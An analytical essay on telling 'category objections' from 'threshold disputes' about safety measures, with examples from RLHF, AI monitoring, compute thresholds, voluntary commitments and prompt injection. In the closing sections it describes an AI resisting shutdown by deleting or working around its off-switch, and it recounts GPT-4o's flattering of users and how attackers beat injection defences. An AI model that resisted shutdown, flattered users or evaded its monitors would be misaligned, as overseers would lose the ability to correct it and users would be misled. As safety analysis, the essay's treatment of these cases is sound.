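# Category objections and threshold disputes: is a safety proposal's flaw in its settings or in its design?

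## What is the difference between a category objection and a threshold dispute?

Critics of a safety measure can complain that it has the wrong setting, or that no setting would make it work. People can make either complaint about a household smoke alarm. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2011), a short training sheet, explains that a detector that is too sensitive gives nuisance alarms, and one that is not sensitive enough may fail to sound when there is smoke. In buildings larger than a one- or two-family house, an inspector should test the detector's sensitivity within a year of installation and every other year after that, and bring it back into the manufacturer's range if it has drifted.

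Now suppose that a family has put up the same alarm to warn of carbon monoxide, a gas that a faulty boiler can give off. Recalibration will not help, because the alarm responds to smoke and the gas contains none. The mistake is easy to make. UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation, surveyed 2,010 US adults in May 2026, and a quarter were not confident that they could tell a smoke alarm from a carbon monoxide alarm. The family's alarm could pass every test on an inspector's training sheet and still give them no protection from the gas.

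The complaint about sensitivity is a **threshold dispute**, a disagreement about which setting of an otherwise acceptable design is right. The complaint about carbon monoxide is a **category objection**, the claim that no setting of a proposal's parameters would make it acceptable because the flaw is in its design. A parameter is anything people can change while the design stays the same, such as a number, a budget, a deadline or the amount of data. The design is whatever the proposal must keep to remain the same proposal. People can disagree about which features are part of the design and which are parameters, and some arguments about AI safeguards turn out to be about that.

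A category objection is always about a particular job. The family's alarm is a good smoke alarm, and the objection is to using it as a carbon monoxide alarm. A threshold dispute can be just as serious, since a family can die in a fire because their smoke alarm's sensitivity was set too low, even though fixing the setting takes minutes.

### Why the difference matters

A threshold dispute calls for adjusting the settings, but if a category objection holds, adjustment won't help, and the options are a new design, a narrower use or abandonment. The family could choose a new design by buying a combination alarm that detects both smoke and carbon monoxide. It could narrow the old alarm's use by keeping it only for smoke and adding a carbon monoxide alarm. It could also throw the old alarm away, but that would be a poor choice because the family still needs to detect fires. Abandonment makes sense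 for a device that has no other use.

Confusing the two kinds of complaint is harmful in either direction. A family that mistakes its carbon monoxide problem for a sensitivity problem will turn up the sensitivity of its smoke alarm. It will then wake to more false alarms and still get no warning of the gas. Probably worst of all, it will believe it has dealt with the danger. The opposite error is to throw out a sound design because somebody set it badly.

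The two also require different evidence. People can settle many threshold disputes by measuring how a safeguard performs at several settings and choosing among them. A category objection also covers settings that nobody has tried, so past failures cannot establish it without a reason to expect those settings to fail too.

### Four safeguards and the complaints against them

Four AI safeguards attract complaints of both kinds.

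Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: people evaluate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their evaluations, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is useful because people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate it or write a rule for it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant approach to aligning large language models after their initial training.

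OpenAI's explanation of a faulty ChatGPT update is an example of a complaint about settings. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to the mix of reward signals in training. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. If that is right, OpenAI can keep its training method and correct the weight given to each signal.

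Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to RLHF as a method. They write that its failures "are not engineering accidents". They argue that an RLHF system can have at most two of three properties: representing the values of a diverse population, being feasible to compute, and resisting manipulation. They want the field to stop asking how to fix RLHF and start asking which trade-offs to accept.

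Sometimes the same text contains both complaints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, has a table of common RLHF failures with a cause and some countermeasures for each. It attributes sycophancy to preference data that reward agreement, and it recommends two adjustments: prompts that call for disagreement and labels for truthfulness. The same passage also states that RLHF "does not enforce hard constraints", so safety rules may also need a rule checker or formal verification. Adding more truthfulness labels would not make RLHF enforce those rules.

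Monitoring is the second safeguard. A monitor is a person or program that watches an AI system's outputs, actions or written reasoning and raises an alarm. An automatic monitor may give each action a suspicion score, and a threshold dispute is about how high the score must be before a human reviewer steps in. If the threshold is too low, false alarms swamp the reviewers, and if it is too high, bad actions get through. The category objection is that the monitor looks at the wrong thing, or at something the AI system can disguise. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, raises this worry about evaluations, the tests a developer runs on a model. The testers may not be checking for the right things or in the right way, or the model may have "found a way to defeat your checks".

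OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update shows how both complaints can apply to one set of checks. Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. A critic could say that OpenAI required too much evidence to stop a launch. A critic could also object to the trial itself, which relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences. OpenAI concedes that it lacked the right signals to show sycophancy. People tend to like flattery, so a trial with ten times as many users would presumably have given the same positive result.

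A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a developer takes on legal duties that don't apply below it. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs while training a model. Critics often complain that the number is arbitrary and will soon be out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a policy report for California, accepts both points but still defends thresholds. It compares them to speed limits, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary.

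Other criticism concerns what the threshold measures. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats compute thresholds as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters, and examines how rules based on proxies fail to achieve their purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued that requirements about the properties of models should be part of a broader regime that addresses the risks of a developer's activities as a whole. Its examples include the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders. The argument is about regulation in general, but an opponent of compute thresholds could easily use it, because counting training operations can't identify a saboteur on the staff, wherever the threshold is set.

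The last of the four is the voluntary commitment, a developer's public promise about safety that no law requires it to make or keep. The best-known examples are company safety policies for advanced models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A commitment can also be quite small, like OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block launches based on qualitative warnings, even when user trials look good.

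Pistillo (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, thinks the company policies are too coarse. He recommends making these promises more fine-grained, with a well-defined set of metrics that he calls "precursory capabilities". *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that promises may not be enough, because unless the law requires public reporting, the public has no assurance that a developer tested its model before release. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and limitations, although it had committed to reporting such information publicly. Finer metrics would not resolve this objection, since a company could decline to report those too.

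I label each of these complaints by what it claims, whether or not the claim is true. Sahoo and colleagues are making a category objection even if their argument is flawed. OpenAI's diagnosis of a badly weighted signal is a threshold dispute, though it may understate the method's problems.

### The labels and their neighbours

Neither "category objection" nor "threshold dispute" is an established term. They are descriptions, and the critics above do not use them. Several existing distinctions come close:

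- Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better practice could address within RLHF, and "fundamental" ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome.
- Some alignment researchers call a problem "patch-resistant" when simple fixes move it elsewhere and do not remove it, which is a warning against easy repairs and stops short of saying that no repair exists.
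- In the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, separates objections based on the limits of technology from ethical objections that are independent of what the technology can do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes the technological objections as contingent, while Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call an objection principled if it would stand even after engineers and politicians had dealt with the practical concerns.

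A category objection need not be principled in Skerker and colleagues' sense. The only problem with a smoke alarm in a carbon monoxide leak is that it does not go off, and nobody would object to its design if it did.

A category objection is different from an accusation of a "category mistake", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives "The number two is blue" as a standard example. Such sentences are odd in a way that plain falsehoods are not, and the most popular explanation has been that they are grammatical but meaningless. Ryle argued that the separation of mind from body, and with it the whole mind-body problem, rests on a mistake of this sort. A category objection does not imply that a claim is meaningless. The sentence "This smoke alarm will warn you of carbon monoxide" has a clear meaning but is false. Somebody who defends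 RLHF or a compute threshold against a category objection may likewise be wrong, but is not talking nonsense.

The word "threshold" can be confusing because a compute threshold can face a category objection. A driver who wants the speed limit raised from 65 to 70 miles per hour is engaged in a threshold dispute. Someone who points out that a drunk driver is dangerous even at 40, and that no speed limit will get him off the road, is raising a category objection to speed limits as a remedy for drunk driving. Similarly, a legislator who wants to raise a compute threshold tenfold disputes its setting, while one who thinks training compute is a poor guide to danger at any number objects to its design. Threshold disputes often involve no legal threshold, as when people disagree about how many people should rate a model's answers or how often a company should publish its safety tests.

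## How can the distinction be stated exactly?

A proposal for a safeguard nearly always describes many possible safeguards. Someone who suggests training a filter on examples of harmful requests has left open how many examples to use, and a filter trained on fifty will behave differently from one trained on fifty thousand. Let D be the design and θ a complete set of choices about everything the design leaves open. D(θ) is one version of the safeguard, and the proposal is the set of all such versions.

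Both definitions are short in this notation:

- A threshold dispute is a disagreement in which both sides accept that D(θ) meets the standard for some θ, and differ about which θ.
- A category objection is the claim that D(θ) fails the standard for every θ.

The standard is the level of performance that counts as acceptable, such as a maximum failure rate.

A category objection claims that every version of a proposal fails, so one working version is enough to refute it. Past failures do not establish the objection by themselves, because a defender can admit that everything built so far was useless and still maintain that another version would work.

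Category objections and threshold disputes are also not opposites. In a threshold dispute, both parties agree that a good setting exists. If a critic claims that no setting will work and a defender claims that one will, they are arguing over a category objection, even if they discuss only numbers.

### A filter with a floor

Suppose a filter trained on n examples misses a share 0.02 + 1/n of harmful cases. It misses 4% of them with 50 examples, 3% with 100, and 2.0001% with a million. More examples shrink the 1/n term towards zero but leave the 0.02 unchanged. That 2% is the floor, the part of an error that remains however far a parameter is adjusted.

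For any standard above the floor, the number of examples needed is 1 divided by the gap between the standard and 0.02. No number of examples is enough to meet a standard at or below the floor.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Examples needed | What the complaint "it misses too many" amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | Threshold dispute |
| 2.1% | 1,000 | Threshold dispute |
| 2.01% | 10,000 | Threshold dispute |
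| 2% | No number is enough | Category objection |
| 1% | No number is enough | Category objection |

The filter is the same in every row, and it will always miss at least 2% of harmful cases. The standard determines whether that flaw rules out the design, so the same flaw can be the subject of a threshold dispute under one standard and a category objection under another.

Real learning curves can have this shape. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides the curve for a typical application into a region with too little data to learn much, a middle region where error falls as a power law (a fixed power of the number of examples), and a last region where the remaining error is irreducible. Mislabelled examples are one likely cause of this irreducible error. The researchers confirmed that the floor exists in toy problems, but none of the real applications they studied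 had reached it. The toy filter's floor can be read from its formula, but an engineer whose curve is still falling has to guess where the floor is.

### What has to be fixed first

The table gives a definite verdict only because the example implicitly fixes the standard, the conditions and the boundary of the design. Changing any of these can reverse the verdict.

A sensible standard limits false alarms as well as misses, because a filter that blocks every request misses nothing but is useless. It probably also limits cost and delay.

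The conditions are the circumstances in which the safeguard must meet the standard, such as the model's capability, the presence of adversaries, the incentives of the people involved and the budget. The filter's 2% floor applies to a particular mix of harmful requests. If attackers study the filter and send more of what it tends to miss, the floor might rise to 5%, and then the filter could not meet even the 3% standard. So a critic thinking of attackers and a defender thinking of ordinary users can both be right.

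The boundary of the design determines which changes count as choosing a new θ and which count as proposing a different design. Suppose a defender answers the 1% standard by putting two filters in a row and blocking any request that either one flags. If their misses are independent, the pair misses (0.02 + 1/n)² of harmful cases, and 13 examples for each filter are enough to get below 1%. Independence is a generous assumption, since two filters trained the same way will tend to miss the same cases, and if their misses coincide completely, the floor stays at 2%. But even if the defender is right that the misses are independent, the critic can reply that the proposal was for one filter.

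A complete category objection therefore has the form "no version of this design, with its boundary drawn here, meets this standard under these conditions". "RLHF cannot make AI safe" specifies little beyond the design, so it may be true or false depending on which boundary, standard and conditions are filled in.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians make a similar distinction between bias and variance. If the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a fresh random sample, the models will differ because the samples do. Variance measures how much they differ, and bias measures how far their average prediction is from the truth. Fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, for example, produces bias. More data reduces variance but does not remove this bias. For squared error the division is exact, because expected error equals the sum of squared bias, variance, and noise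 that no model could predict. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), uses a related split between estimation error, which comes from having a limited sample, and approximation error, which comes from the limits of the kind of model chosen.

A miss rate does not divide as neatly into bias, variance and noise, but the toy filter's 1/n behaves like variance and its 0.02 like bias and noise. A complaint about bias can be a threshold dispute if the proposal leaves the kind of model open, because the kind of model is then part of θ and the designer can switch to a more flexible one. A more flexible model usually has less bias, though it tends to need more data to keep its variance down.

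Noise is harder to remove. A chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question, and no filter can tell them apart from the question alone. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the given inputs. To get below it, the designer has to give the filter more information, such as the user's history. This limit can therefore support a good category objection to filtering on the text alone, but not to filtering in general.

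*Cliff-Learning* (2023) includes a simple case that can be worked out in full. A classifier sorts points into two classes, and along the one direction that matters, each class forms a bell curve centred s standard deviations from the dividing line. As the training sample grows, the classifier's error falls as a power law towards a floor of Φ(−s), the share of a bell curve that lies more than s standard deviations below its mean. The floor is about 2.3% for s = 2 and 0.13% for s = 3. If the data has more dimensions, the classifier needs more examples to reach the same error, but the floor stays the same. More data will therefore help a classifier that performs badly because it has too many dimensions for its sample, but not one that performs badly because the two classes overlap in what it measures.

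Measured floors are harder to interpret. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) examines models that learn one task and then move to another. Some error on the later task remains even when the fitted curve is extended. The paper found that this error depended on the available data and on how different the two tasks were, so it can't be read as the later task's Bayes error alone. Any floor is relative to what is held fixed, and experimenters may be holding more fixed than they realise.

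### Intermediate cases

Many objections hold only under some conditions, and for AI safeguards the most important condition is probably the model's capability. Suppose that the toy filter's floor rises by half a percentage point with each new generation of models, because newer models can phrase harmful material in subtler ways. Under a 3% standard, the first generation needs 100 examples, the second needs 200, and no number is enough for the third. Engineers who had seen doubling their data work once would have good reason to try it again, but it would fail.

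Casper and colleagues argue this way about RLHF. They say that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and that this problem will be especially severe with superhuman models. Researchers disagree similarly about debate, a technique in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Some treat its known weaknesses as problems to solve. Others expect it to break down with sufficiently superhuman models and would use it only at intermediate levels of capability. The second group has a category objection to debate as a permanent solution, but not to using it for now.

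Some designs can meet each requirement separately but not all of them together. If the two bell curves with s = 2 represent harmful and harmless cases, a classifier with its dividing line in the middle misses 2.3% of harmful cases and raises false alarms on 2.3% of harmless ones. Moving the line to cut misses to 1% raises false alarms to about 4.7%. The line can be placed to keep either rate below 1%, but not both. Sahoo and colleagues' argument that RLHF can have at most two of three desirable properties has the same structure. Such objections are category objections to the whole list of requirements, and a defender can answer them by giving up one requirement.

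Conflicts between conditions are easier to escape. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to catch a smouldering mattress may go off whenever someone makes toast. Every setting then fails in either the bedroom or the kitchen, but each room has a setting that suits it, so a family can solve the problem by buying two alarms. A critic who shows that every setting fails somewhere has therefore not ruled out choosing a different setting for each place. To rule that out, the critic must show that there is a single place where every setting fails.

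Other repairs exist but cost too much. If an expert charges $100 to label each example, the toy filter can meet the 3% standard for $10,000, but meeting the 2.01% standard costs $1 million. A team with $50,000 can buy 500 examples and reach 2.2%. If the budget is one of the conditions, no affordable version meets the 2.01% standard, and the category objection holds until the team finds more money or a cheaper expert. The team has a threshold dispute over how much to spend if the budget is negotiable. Casper and colleagues list the trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback among RLHF's fundamental problems, which makes sense if limited budgets are a permanent condition.

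How much more data a stricter standard requires depends on the shape of the curve as well as its floor. With a 1/n curve, cutting the error above the floor to a tenth takes ten times as much data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes a case in which error falls faster. If a learner has to master K equally common situations, the share it has not mastered after D examples is e^(−D/K), and cutting that share to a tenth takes only about 2.3 × K more examples, wherever it starts. If a few situations are common and most are rare, the curve is a power law again. Exponential curves do occur in machine learning, but only under strong assumptions, such as a clear gap between the classes or deliberately selected training examples. A team that selects its examples well might therefore be able to meet a standard that would require too much data with random sampling, even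 though the floor is the same.

Knowledge can be as scarce as money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a well-known list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, contains the disclaimer "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle". Yudkowsky thinks we could probably succeed if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. His objection is that we do not have the textbook. This objection applies to every method that people could find in time, but one lucky discovery would remove it.

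Yudkowsky also states his standard, which is unusual and helpful. He asks only for good reason to believe that a powerful AI will not kill literally everyone, and says that anyone who thinks he demands more has misread him, so critics can't dismiss his pessimism as perfectionism. In many other arguments, people are really disagreeing about the standard. One engineer may accept a 3% miss rate because other safeguards back up the filter, while another may insist on 1% because a single miss could be a catastrophe. They agree about the curve, so further experiments on the filter won't settle their disagreement. To an onlooker, it will seem that one has found a fatal flaw and the other is denying it.

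People who apply different standards can still have a real disagreement about which standard is appropriate. *Disagreements*, an introduction to philosophical work on the subject, discusses two people who differ over whether their dinner is delicious. On one account, they are negotiating which standard to use. The engineers' disagreement is also real, and they would settle it sooner if they knew it was about a standard. Casper and colleagues apply such a standard when they class raters' simple mistakes as a tractable problem. Nobody can eliminate these mistakes entirely, so there is a floor, but Casper and colleagues think it can be made low enough.

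### When does a repair produce a different proposal?

People can write down the standard and the conditions in advance, but the boundary of the design is harder to specify, because they find out where they want it only when somebody suggests a repair they had not thought of. A defender who is allowed any repair can turn a smoke alarm into a carbon monoxide alarm by replacing the sensor, and then claim that the original proposal was sound.

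Philosophers of science have met this problem with theories. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) gave the best-known account in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He thought that scientists usually work on a research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, and when a prediction fails, scientists change something in the belt. The hard core of Isaac Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the law of gravitation and looked for another body that might be pulling on the planet, or for a fault in the observations.

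The hard core corresponds closely to the design, and the belt to the parameters. *Research Programs*, an entry in the PhilPapers index of philosophical work, describes changes to the belt as shifts between phases of the same programme. Similarly, changing θ gives another version of the same safeguard. In RLHF, the core would be the method's three steps, and the belt would include the number of raters and their instructions.

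Arguments about AI often confuse the failure of one version of a method with the failure of the method itself. In a footnote in Lakatos and Musgrave, Lakatos complained of a similar confusion in the philosopher Karl Popper, whose work he was revising. Popper had called Marxism irrefutable and had also said that it had been refuted. Lakatos thought both statements could be true if the first was about Marxism's core and the second was about that core combined with a particular set of auxiliary assumptions. The flattering GPT-4o update was likewise a failure of one version of a training method. Critics who cite it as a failure of the method are making a different claim, unless they can show how the two failures are connected.

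Lakatos is less helpful on how to tell which claims belong to the core. In his account, a programme's supporters decide which claims to protect, and the core emerges slowly, by trial and error. That may be acceptable in physics, but if a safeguard's supporters can decide over time which features are essential, they can always answer an objection by saying that the feature under attack was never essential. A young proposal may also have no settled core for a critic to object to.

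His earlier work on mathematics shows where this can end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his imaginary classroom, in which students discuss the conjecture that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Somebody then offers a counterexample, a solid picture frame with 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, for which the result is 0. One way to save the conjecture is to restrict it to solids without holes. But if its defenders exclude each new counterexample in this way, they will be left claiming only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.

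The claim "RLHF works if you do it properly" can be tested if doing it properly means using a specified number of trained raters. If it means doing whatever turns out to work, the claim is true by definition and no failure could count against it. Critics can also make their position true by definition if they count every detail of current practice as part of the design, so that any improvement counts as an admission that the design was flawed.

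Lakatos proposed a standard for repairs. A change to the belt is progressive if the new theory makes surprising predictions and at least some of them come true, and a programme degenerates if its changes only explain away past failures. For a safeguard, the equivalent of a surprising prediction might be success against attacks that nobody had tried when the engineers made the repair. A filter that needs a new patch for every new trick is degenerating. This standard is a good guide to whether to keep working on a safeguard, but it doesn't determine whether the repaired safeguard is still the same design, because engineers can make a worthless repair without changing the core or make an excellent one by replacing it.

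The comparison is also limited. In the same essay, Lakatos held that nothing falsifies a theory until a better one comes along. Scientists can reasonably keep a flawed theory because it still helps them ask questions, but a family gains nothing by relying on a smoke alarm to detect carbon monoxide until someone invents a better device.

### A long series of small repairs

Even honest defenders and critics may be unable to say where a design ends. Suppose a company trains a model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with 10,000 human ratings. If it replaces one rating with one from another AI system, it is surely still using RLHF. Replacing a second or a third cannot make the difference either. By the same reasoning, the method is still RLHF after all 10,000 ratings have been replaced, even though no human feedback is left.

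This is a version of the sorites paradox, which philosophers usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a word that is true at one end of a series of values and false at the other, a dimension along which those values decide whether the word applies, and tiny steps between neighbouring values. The 10,000 ratings satisfy all three conditions. The argument also runs backwards: a million grains are a heap, removing one never changes that, and so a single grain is a heap. A defender can use the forward version to argue that a method remains the same method after any repair made in small enough steps. A critic can start from the all-AI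 version and use the backward argument to claim that no method with human raters was ever RLHF. Most philosophers who study vagueness think the reasoning is faulty, though they disagree about where.

Epistemicists hold that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins and that we cannot find out what it is. If they are right, some particular rating marks the end of RLHF, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether a repair counts. A rival view, supervaluationism, is more useful here. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. They call a sentence true if it is true on every such way, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither.

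The same method works for a category objection. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raters are better than people at spotting harm, so that the floor falls steadily from 2% when people supply all the ratings to 0.5% when they supply none. Where the boundary of RLHF lies doesn't matter under a 3% standard, because even the all-human version can pass and the objection fails. It doesn't matter under a 0.4% standard either, because even the all-AI version fails and the objection holds. It does matter under a 1% standard, which the company can meet only by getting more than two thirds of its ratings from AI. The objection then holds if RLHF requires at least half of the ratings to be human, but fails if a tenth is enough.

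The vagueness matters only in the 1% case. If an objection holds under every reasonable boundary, a defender cannot answer it by pointing out that the boundary is blurred. A single grain is not a heap, even though there is no sharp line between heaps and non-heaps. The critic should say which boundary they are assuming when the objection holds under only some of them.

### Is the boundary only a matter of words?

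A practical reader may have lost patience by now. If training with mostly AI ratings works, who cares whether it is still called RLHF?

*Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a way to test this reply. It starts with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side. The man's friends argue over whether he goes round the squirrel. They agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so once they distinguish two meanings of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. To find out whether another dispute is like this, Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and checking whether the parties can still state a disagreement. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world.

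Two people arguing over the company's 10,000 ratings can therefore try to state their disagreement without the term "RLHF" or phrases such as "the same design". They may find that they agree about everything else, including the error rates, the price, and who should have a say in how the model behaves. If so, their dispute was only verbal and they can stop. More often they will still disagree about something. For example, one of them may have supported the original method because it let ordinary people influence the model, which the repaired method does not.

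The remaining disagreement is about whether the repair gives up what made the proposal attractive. A family could make its smoke alarm effective against carbon monoxide by hiring somebody to sit beside it all night with a gas meter. Whether or not we call this an improved smoke alarm, the family no longer has what it wanted, which was something cheap that let everyone sleep. Repairs to AI safeguards can have the same problem. Requiring an expert to read every action before an AI system takes it might make a monitor more accurate, but would give up the speed that was the reason for using the system. Turning a voluntary commitment into a legal duty removes the need for the developer's consent, and the developer may have accepted the commitment because it was voluntary.

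This suggests drawing the boundary around the features that supporters rely on when they argue for the proposal. The boundary will differ between supporters. A repair that triples the price may ruin a safeguard for someone who liked it because it was cheap, and make no difference to someone who liked it because it was fast. The boundary will also still be vague, since no single extra dollar makes a cheap safeguard expensive. But arguing about these features is better than arguing about a name, and supporters can say in advance how much they would pay or how long they would wait.

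Names still matter in some cases. Chalmers points out that deciding whether someone has broken a law often requires settling what its words mean, and that the same is true of contracts and promises. If a company has promised to train its models on human feedback, whether the version with 9,000 AI ratings keeps that promise depends on what "human feedback" means, and the company's customers are entitled to an answer.

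## What tests show which kind of objection it is?

Critics can't try every version of a safeguard to confirm a category objection, so they rely on indirect evidence. Each of the six tests below provides some, but any one can mislead, so it is worth running several.

A recent argument about computer security is a good case for these tests. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post compares two ways in which software can wrongly treat data as instructions. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command written in the language SQL, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Prompt injection is the corresponding flaw in software built on language models. For example, a recruiter's program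 might give a model a CV to score, and the model may follow instructions written in the CV.

Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix. He calls the comparison dangerous because people who know how to fix SQL injection tend to assume that prompt injection works the same way.

To test whether this is a category objection, we need to specify a design, a standard and conditions. The design here is a general-purpose AI agent that carries out tasks with tools such as email, reads text from strangers and relies on its model to ignore any instructions in that text. Its settings include the amount of safety training, the wording of the developer's instructions and the filters on incoming text. The standard is that a stranger's text never causes a harmful action. The conditions include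 attackers who know how the defence works and can keep trying. The standard is strict, but parameterised queries meet the equivalent one for databases.

### The limit test

One test is to push the parameter the defender wants to adjust as far as it will go while holding everything else fixed. If the extreme can't be reached in practice, we can still ask whether the problem would remain with unlimited data or money. If the failure vanishes, that suggests a threshold dispute. If it shrinks only to a floor, as the toy filter's did at 2%, the answer depends on whether that floor is below the failure rate the standard allows. The failure may also get worse, as when a smoke alarm at maximum sensitivity goes off all day. That shows only that the best setting is somewhere in the middle, and the critic still has to show that the best setting isn't good enough.

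For the AI agent, the obvious parameter is training against injected instructions. The limit test most often misleads when failure rates are measured under easy conditions, because they tell us little about the limit under hard ones. On a fixed set of test cases, enough training can bring the failure rate close to zero, which makes the objection look like a threshold dispute that is nearly settled. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that most of a group of published defences with excellent scores failed once testers could adapt to them. The earlier scores were accurate for the conditions under which they were measured.

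Even a low minimum failure rate is a problem when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a defence fails on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training that cuts the failure rate to 0.1% reduces this chance to about 10%, but it rises to 63% again after 1,000 attempts. Any minimum above zero therefore fails the strict standard if attackers can try without limit or consequence, and *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that the minimum cannot be zero in current model designs. Developers can change the conditions attackers face without changing the model's failure rate. David C advises them to log what their systems do and respond to failed actions, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

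### The joint requirements test

One test is to list everything the safeguard must do, preferably before seeing any results, and then look for one setting that does all of it. If no setting does, at least one requirement has to be dropped.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta says, an agent working on its own should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

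- it processes untrustworthy text;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant would ideally have all three, but Meta describes how the assistant could give up any one of them. It could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

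Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions, so the list of conflicting requirements has a fourth item, which is working without supervision. Leaving out that item would lead someone to conclude that a full-featured email assistant is impossible, when it only needs supervision. The test can also mislead if the list includes requirements that nobody needs at the same time. For example, Meta notes that an agent could browse the web and then open internal files, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

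A setting that works in theory can also fail in use. Meta warns that users may approve requests without reading them, and that human approval is poorly suited to some jobs, such as background processes. Failing to find a workable setting doesn't prove that none exists. Meta rightly presents the Rule of Two as an engineering judgement about current models.

### The recurrence test

One test is to fix the failure, check whether it returns in its original form or in similar ones, and repeat this for several rounds. If it doesn't return, it was probably a matter of settings, but if it keeps coming back in new forms, that suggests the fixes are treating symptoms.

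In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. It found such a powerful use for fuel ships that the organisers changed the rules. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the rest of the fleet.

A problem that keeps moving like this is patch-resistant. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, says that alleged cases usually come from one of two sources.

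One source is a convergent instrumental strategy, a course of action that helps with almost any goal. The entry's example is avoiding shutdown, since an AI that has been switched off can't pursue anything. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function, and an AI able to modify itself deletes it. They penalise the deletion, so the AI writes a new function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise that too, and the AI builds a separate system to carry on its work while it is off. Each penalty blocks one way of getting around shutdown, but the AI still has the same reason to look for others.

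The other source is the complexity of what people want. Programmers who want to make people happy might tell an AI to produce smiles, since smiles and happiness usually go together. But the plan that produces the most smiles involves forcing people's faces into smiles. If the programmers redefine the goal as the brain states that normally lie behind smiles, the best plan is to give people heroin. If they then exclude artificial drugs, the best plan is to alter people's genes so that their bodies make their own. Any simple description of happiness will be maximized by something the programmers didn't intend.

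Telling the two sources apart helps in choosing a remedy. A better description of happiness would help with the smiles but not with the shutdown button, because the programmers' wishes about the button were clear from the start.

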